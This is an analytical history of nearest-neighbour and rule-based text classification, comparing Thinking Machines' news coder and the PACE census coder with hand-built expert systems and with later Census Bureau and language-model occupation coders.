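The scores add up to 170 for aerospace, 160 for airlines, 80 for contracts and 60 for earnings. If a code needs 100 points, the program assigns aerospace and airlines. If an editor would have chosen those two and contracts, recall, the share of the right codes that the program finds, is two out of three. Precision, the share of the program's codes that are right, is 100%. Lowering the threshold to 50 raises recall to 100% but cuts precision to 75%, because the program also assigns earnings.

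The choice of threshold therefore matters. Lewis and Menkov later studied three nearest-neighbour classifiers and found an apparently systematic problem with how one of them, popular for classifying text, set its thresholds.

With about 50,000 stored stories and 350 possible codes, Masand, Linoff and Waltz's program reached about 80% recall and 70% precision, and took about two seconds per story. For every 100 codes the editors had assigned, it found about 80 and added about 34 that they had not assigned. It made too many errors for a service that needs accurate codes without human checking, but it could be useful for routing stories or suggesting codes to an editor.

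The researchers built the program in about two person-months, not counting the work on SEEKER or the editors' coding of the stored stories. Dow Jones had already paid for that coding, which would take more than 800 hours for 50,000 stories at one minute each.

In 1993 the group tested how much query length and database size affected the results, this time with about 87,000 stories and a search system called CMDRS (Connection Machine Document Retrieval System). The group measured performance by multiplying recall by precision, so 80% recall and 70% precision give 0.56. Lengthening the query from 10 words to more than 200 raised the product from 0.53 to 0.60, and 40 to 80 words were enough to find useful matches. Queries of hundreds of words, which had seemed to justify exhaustive search, were therefore of limited value for this task.

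Database size mattered far more. The product was only 0.22 with 10,000 stories, equivalent to about 47% on both measures, and 0.57 with 80,000, or about 75% on both. This is good evidence for Waltz's view that memory-based reasoning needs a large store of cases, at least when there are hundreds of codes and some are rare. But the 1992 program had already reached about 0.56 with 50,000 stories, which suggests that the benefit of adding stories was levelling off. The comparison is loose because the two set-ups differed and the figures are rounded.

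### A news coder built from rules

The Carnegie Group, a company that built expert systems, had tackled a similar task with rules written by hand. In *A News Story Categorization System*, Hayes, Knecht and Cellio describe a program that assigned six broad categories out of a possible 72, such as metals, shipping and war. It first looked for words and phrases that suggested a category, then applied further rules to check whether they were misleading. For instance, "battle" and "struggle" might suggest war, but the program would reject that category if it also found "tennis".

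The rules took about six person-months to write. On 500 new stories, Hayes and colleagues reported an average of 93% for both recall and precision, well above the figures for the memory-based program. But they had adjusted these scores by having an employee who had not worked on the system judge each disagreement between the program and the human coders. The employee did not know which side had made which choice, and debatable cases counted in the program's favour. Before the adjustment, the six categories averaged 84% recall and 72% precision, close to the result of Masand, Linoff and Waltz.

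The adjustment was reasonable, since human coders also make mistakes. Hayes and colleagues found that the coders averaged only 94% recall by the same standard. The unadjusted scores are still the better comparison with the memory-based program, because it had to reproduce its editors' choices.

Even this comparison is rough, because Carnegie's program picked out six topics from general news, while the memory-based one chose among some 350 codes for press releases. If each category had taken a person-month, writing rules for 350 would have taken 29 years of work. The actual time would probably have been lower, because categories can share vocabulary and rules, but it would still have been far more than two months.

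The shipping category shows another possible advantage of stored examples. The human coders gave this code to stories about rough weather on the St. Lawrence Seaway but not on the Rhine, because they knew which waterway interested shippers. A rule-writer has to discover such a habit before writing a rule for it. If its database contains enough similar stories, a memory-based program can reproduce the habit even if nobody has noticed it, but it would copy the coders' mistakes just as readily.

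Hayes and colleagues had considered using statistics to choose the words and phrases, and mentioned the Connection Machine as an interesting possibility for such work, but they decided that people could make finer distinctions. Their results are consistent with this and also show how much labour those distinctions required.

### The claim about Internet search engines

When Waltz died in 2012, John Markoff wrote in a *New York Times* obituary that Waltz's work on case-based reasoning at Thinking Machines "provided the foundation for today's Internet search engines" (quoted in Buderi, *Computer Science Legend David Waltz, MIT and Columbia Vet, Dies at 68*).

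The company built an early Internet search system in a project led by Kahle. In 1989 it enlisted Dow Jones, Apple and the accounting firm KPMG Peat Marwick to help design the system, called Wide Area Information Servers, or WAIS. Markoff reported in *For Shakespeare, Just Log On* in July 1991 that an experimental library already linked 150 universities to 40 sources of information, from health data to Shakespeare's plays. Users typed ordinary English phrases and refined the results with relevance feedback. Thinking Machines gave the software away, which presumably helped it spread.

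The group's contribution was to show early on that people could search large collections of full text interactively, using ordinary language and examples of what they wanted. "Foundation" is too strong a word for this work, because inverted indexes, ranking by weighted words and relevance feedback all existed before the group began. For very large databases, the group also abandoned signatures, the most distinctive part of its first system. Masand and Stanfill themselves credited the standard way of ranking documents to years of experiments across the wider field. Web search engines also came to rely on links between pages, which played no part in the group's work.

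Nearest-neighbour search is now common in systems that supply documents to language models. A program turns each passage and each question into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and gives the model the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. For large collections, it usually uses an index that finds approximate nearest neighbours without checking every passage.

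## Classifying census returns: building the system and judging the result

The group's news coder and the Carnegie Group's rules had worked on different stories with different codes, so their scores gave little basis for judging which method was better. The US Census Bureau offered a closer comparison because it had a large file of answers with expert-checked codes and had already spent years building an expert system to assign those codes.

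The long form of the 1990 census asked people about their work, and each of an estimated 22 million returns needed one of 232 industry codes and one of 504 occupation codes. Assigning the codes by hand would have cost about $15 million. Four of the answers were free text: the employer's name, the industry, the occupation and the daily duties. For example, one respondent was an apprentice electrician who wired machinery in a photographic battery division at a firm called Essex Electric. The correct industry code was "photographic equipment and supplies", and the correct occupation code was "electrician apprentices".

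### The Bureau's expert system

The Bureau's program was AIOCS, the Automated Industry and Occupation Coding System. *Automated Coding Research at the Census Bureau*, a 1994 review by Bureau researchers Gillman and Appel, explains how it worked. The program held 20,593 phrases describing industries and 30,359 describing occupations, originally from the index that clerks used for coding by hand. For each return, it took the most informative word, retrieved every phrase that contained it, and scored the phrases by how well they matched the answer. If the best phrase scored high enough, the return got that phrase's code. Otherwise the program tried another word. A few key words triggered special rules that assigned a code without any search. Experts repeatedly reviewed the results on test files and amended the phrases.

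*Using Expert Systems to Model and Improve Survey Classification Processes* (Conrad, 1997) treats AIOCS as mostly a weighted dictionary that a computer had generated from the coding manual, with only a small set of true rules. If so, the comparison was more between the manual's wording and the public's than between rules and examples. The manual's wording fit the returns poorly. When Gillman and Appel ran about 200,000 returns through AIOCS, only 51% of the industry phrases and 43% of the occupation phrases were ever among the top three candidates for a return.

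The public's wording came from a sample of 132,247 answers to the 1980 census. In 1986 clerks coded each answer three times and experts reviewed the codes, so that the Bureau could measure how well AIOCS worked. Robert Creecy and two colleagues then used the sample to train a Bayesian classifier on an ordinary computer. The classifier did worse than AIOCS, and the computer could not handle pairs of words, but the attempt suggested that the sample could serve as a training database on a more powerful machine. The Bureau paid Thinking Machines to try this, and the result was PACE, the Parallel Automated Coding Expert.

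### From a form to weighted features

PACE broke each answer into words and tagged every word with the question it answered. "Attorney" in the occupation answer usually meant the person was a lawyer, but in the industry answer it tended to describe the office, and the person was more often a clerk or secretary.

The researchers also left the words as people had written them, although many text programs strip endings so that singular and plural match. In the census sample, 98% of the uses of "attorneys" belonged to the legal services industry, but only 68% of the uses of "attorney". Merging the two words would have lost that difference. Creecy, Masand and colleagues concluded more generally that the data, rather than human intuition, should drive the design.

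Pairs of words could be far more predictive than single words. A return with "shop" in the industry answer had a 24% chance of belonging to general machinery, and one with "machinist" in the occupation answer had a 29% chance. A return with both had a 93% chance. The Essex Electric return had twelve fields (nine words and three numerical fields, such as age), which made 66 possible pairs. About 65,000 training returns produced over 4.5 million features, and the Connection Machine could compute all their weights in under ten minutes.

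PACE used two kinds of weight. The first came from MBRtalk, without the square root. For a feature F, it adds up the squared probabilities of all the categories C:

w(F) = Σ P(C|F)²

The word "weaver" referred to cloth knitters and weavers 84% of the time and to four kinds of basket, wire and metal weaving the rest of the time. Its weight was 0.84² + 0.07² + 0.03² + 0.03², or 0.71. This high weight separates weavers from everyone else, but it adds the same 0.71 to the score of a basket weaver's record as to a cloth weaver's.

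The second kind of weight is P(C|F), where C is the category of the stored record. A matching record for a cloth weaver now gets 0.84, and the others get 0.07 or 0.03.

### Three ways of combining evidence

Once it had the weights of the matching features, the program had to turn them into a single score for each stored record. The researchers tried adding them, taking the largest, and a third formula:

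score = 1 − Π(1 − w)

Here 1 − w is the chance that a feature points to the wrong category, and the product is the chance that all the features do, if their errors are independent. Three invented records show how the methods differ.

| Matching weights | Sum | Maximum | 1 − Π(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The sum generally favours long answers, and here it ranks the second record above the first, although one feature that is right nine times in ten is better evidence than four weak ones. The maximum gets that comparison right but ranks the third record above the second, because it does not reflect the agreement among the second record's four features. Only the third formula puts all three in the right order, with scores of 0.9, 0.76 and 0.4.

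Its scores are not true probabilities, however, because the features overlap. If "shop", "machinist" and the pair all count, the score is 1 − 0.76 × 0.71 × 0.07 = 0.96, although the pair alone already reflects both words and gives 0.93. Rare features are a bigger worry because they can get the maximum weight, as in MBRtalk. If a pair occurs in only one training return, a single chance match on it would give that return a perfect score.

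A program that uses the maximum needs only a list of features and their weights for each category, so it can discard the returns. Creecy, Masand and colleagues found that the maximum performed about as well as the sum. For this task, then, much of the benefit of the database seems to have come from its counts rather than from remembering individual returns.

### Votes, confidence and referral

For occupations, the best version let the 12 nearest neighbours vote, each adding its score to the total for its category. In one experiment with 15 neighbours, the closest match to a construction painter's return was "Apprentice Carpenter Painter", which was classified under carpenter apprentices and scored 45. Copying the nearest record's category would have given the wrong answer, but seven of the 15 neighbours were construction painters, with a total of 261 points, and no other category had more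 than 72.

PACE also needed a way to identify the returns it should leave to the clerks. To measure its confidence, it took the winning category's total and divided it by the combined totals of the winner and the runner-up. For the painter's return, the confidence is 261/(261 + 72) = 0.78. If the runner-up had scored 250, it would have been only 0.51. Adjusting the scores this way let the program handle 3% more returns.

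The researchers used test returns to set a separate confidence threshold for each category. For example, the program might give ten test returns the same code, with confidence scores from 0.95 down to 0.35. In descending order of confidence, the first three codes are right, the fourth is wrong, the fifth and sixth are right, and only one of the last four is right. If the Bureau requires 80% accuracy, the threshold can be as low as the sixth return's score, 0.63, because five of the first six codes are right. Including the seventh would cut accuracy to 71%. The program would therefore classify six of the ten returns itself, a coverage of 60%, and refer the other four.

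### Coverage and labour

The actual requirement was to match the clerks, who assigned about 90% of industry codes and 86% of occupation codes correctly. At those accuracy levels, the two systems compared as follows.

| | PACE | AIOCS |
|---|---|---|
| Industry coverage | 63% | 57% |
| Occupation coverage | 57% | 37% |
| Development effort | 4 person-months | 192 person-months |

The best method for industries used word pairs, the category-specific weights and the third formula. For occupations, single words with the other kind of weight, simple addition and the 12-neighbour vote worked better. The researchers tried many variants and chose the best by their results on one sample, which may have slightly inflated the figures.

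Averaged over both codes, PACE covered 60% and AIOCS 47%. Waltz, working from slightly different early figures, estimated the extra saving in clerical work at over $2 million, compared with a cost of about $1 million for the computer.

The gap in labour remains large even after generous corrections. Neither figure includes coding the sample, which AIOCS needed only for testing but PACE could not work without. AIOCS was also a finished system that handled a real census, whereas PACE was an experiment whose builders could borrow text-matching methods from the group's search work. Even if a production version of PACE had taken ten times as long, its 40 person-months would still be about a fifth of the 192 spent on AIOCS. More work on AIOCS also did not reliably improve it. Experts who added phrases and rules were often surprised to find that performance barely changed or got worse.

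PACE could improve with more examples. In a test on industry codes with no referrals, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points as the database grew from a tenth of its size to the full 132,000 returns. Each doubling added 3 to 4 points, and the researchers expected another doubling to bring accuracy to as much as 75%. But that doubling would have required another 132,000 coded returns, and the one after it 264,000 more.

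### The Bureau's doubts

Gillman and Appel called PACE the best system the Bureau had tested, but said that the Bureau had never been able to verify the results independently. They objected that the computer cost over $1 million, and wanted a program that could also run on an interviewer's laptop. More seriously, PACE's training and test returns had both come from the 1980 sample.

In the Bureau's own run on that sample, AIOCS did slightly better than in the group's comparison, coding 58.6% of industries and 37.7% of occupations with error rates of 10.3% and 13.9%. PACE still led by about 4 percentage points for industries and 19 for occupations. But AIOCS then coded 57% and 37% of the real 1990 returns, with lower error rates of 6.2% and 11.8% by the Bureau's quality checks, while PACE was never tested on a new census.

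A similar program from a small company, Lawrence Technologies, gives some idea of what might have happened. It also searched stored returns for near neighbours, though it coded only industries. After training on half of a sample from a current survey, it coded about 53% of the other half. Even after training on the whole survey sample, it coded only 42% of a separate sample from 1990. The 1990 sample was probably harder, because it had 150 cases for every category, even the rare ones. Still, if PACE had also lost ten points, it would have fallen behind AIOCS on industries but still led by about ten points on occupations.

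When the company's program trained on the 1980 census sample and coded the current survey, it could code only 32 of 116,658 cases at a target accuracy of 85%. Its other codes were not necessarily all wrong, but its scores could hardly ever separate reliable codes from unreliable ones, and large numbers of tied scores made this problem worse. The program worked well when it trained on the survey and coded the census. Gillman and Appel suggested that the survey's trained interviewers got complete answers, whereas people filling in their own census forms were often sloppy.

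Today's systems have the same weakness. In *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues report that existing occupation-coding systems get 46–79% of codes right on data like their training data, but that three of them got only 17–26% right on an outside set of jobs. Those three systems read only job titles, which may explain part of the drop.

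### Later census coders

In the 2000 census, the Bureau's automated coder handled 59% of industry answers and 56% of occupation answers, according to *Industry, Occupation, and Class of Worker*, an IPUMS guide to the public data files. Its codes disagreed with the clerks' about 10% of the time for industry and 13% for occupation. The coverage and error rates reported for PACE eight years earlier were nearly the same.

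The Bureau later moved closer to the group's approach when it built a coder for the American Community Survey, its large annual survey. In *Creating an Automated Industry and Occupation Coding Process*, Thompson, Kornbau and Vesely (2014) describe how they built dictionaries from 1.5 million answers that clerks had coded. "Waiter in restaurant", for example, occurred 45 times, and 35 of those answers had the code for waiters. Their first model added up such percentages for each code, much as PACE could add up its category-specific weights. A statistical model that also used facts such as age improved on the first, and experts wrote direct assignments to correct common mistakes. The finished coder coded 56% of industry answers and 43% of occupation answers, with disagreement rates of 4.5% and 5.9%.

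This coder learned from examples but did not keep them. It dropped most phrases that occurred fewer than 30 times, which were the rare cases Waltz had wanted a memory to preserve. It left the difficult answers to clerks.

In late 2025 the Bureau replaced its old autocoder with a language model trained on answers that clerks had coded. Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues report in *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (2026) that coverage rose from 54% to 70% for industries and from 43% to 68% for occupations, at an error rate of about 6%, the maximum allowed for clerks. The share of cases in which the computer assigns both codes rose from 28% to 52%, which spares clerks about 500,000 cases a year. A run now takes about six hours, up from 20 minutes. The team had also tried a search that matched answers to code lists by meaning. It needed much less training data but could return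 plausible wrong codes, and the team chose the trained model.

### Tasks that need knowledge of the world

Cunningham and colleagues accepted PACE as a useful, full-scale system but considered its task simple. They used translation, as well as the steel-mill software, to show where the method would fail. In one of their example sentences, the conductor Neville Marriner played Mozart on a concert tour, and in another, the actor Tom Hulce played Mozart in a film. Whole sentences rarely recur, so a memory-based translator has to split them into chunks and match each chunk separately. Both sentences contain the chunk "played Mozart", but Marriner performed the composer's music and Hulce portrayed him.

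PACE's word pairs suggest a partial answer. Just as "shop" and "machinist" together identify an industry, "played" and "film" together could indicate acting, if the database had enough such sentences. The program could then choose the right sense of the verb, but it would still have to fit the translated chunks together, and PACE had no means of doing anything similar. Cunningham and colleagues were too confident that translation needs an explicit model of the world, since language models now translate well without a hand-built one. However, those models learn from examples through training rather than by retrieving and copying old translations.

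Waltz had listed medical diagnosis, troubleshooting, character recognition and robot arm control as suitable applications. The first three mostly involve choosing among known answers, so the objection hardly affects them. But Waltz also expected the same tools to support "highly intelligent applications of the future", and a high score on a task where old answers can be copied unchanged is weak evidence for that.

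Classification can require more than finding a good match. Conrad distinguished short survey answers, which systems like PACE handle well, from cases where a specialist has to work out which further facts matter. For instance, the equipment used may distinguish a forklift operator from a material handler, while an optometrist and an ophthalmologist differ mainly in their training.

Langezaal and colleagues tested a system that combines retrieval with this sort of knowledge. It searches the official descriptions of occupations for the 30 closest to a person's answers, then has a language model choose among them using coding rules. On 36,062 job descriptions, the right code was among the 30 in 88% of cases, but it was the closest match in only 34.5%. The language model raised accuracy to 42.6%, while human coding centres agreed on 51–56% of the jobs. The system still coded only 2.3% of bookkeepers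 correctly and classified more than half of them as accounting clerks. The two occupations involve similar tasks but different levels of skill, and people seldom mention skill level when they describe their work.
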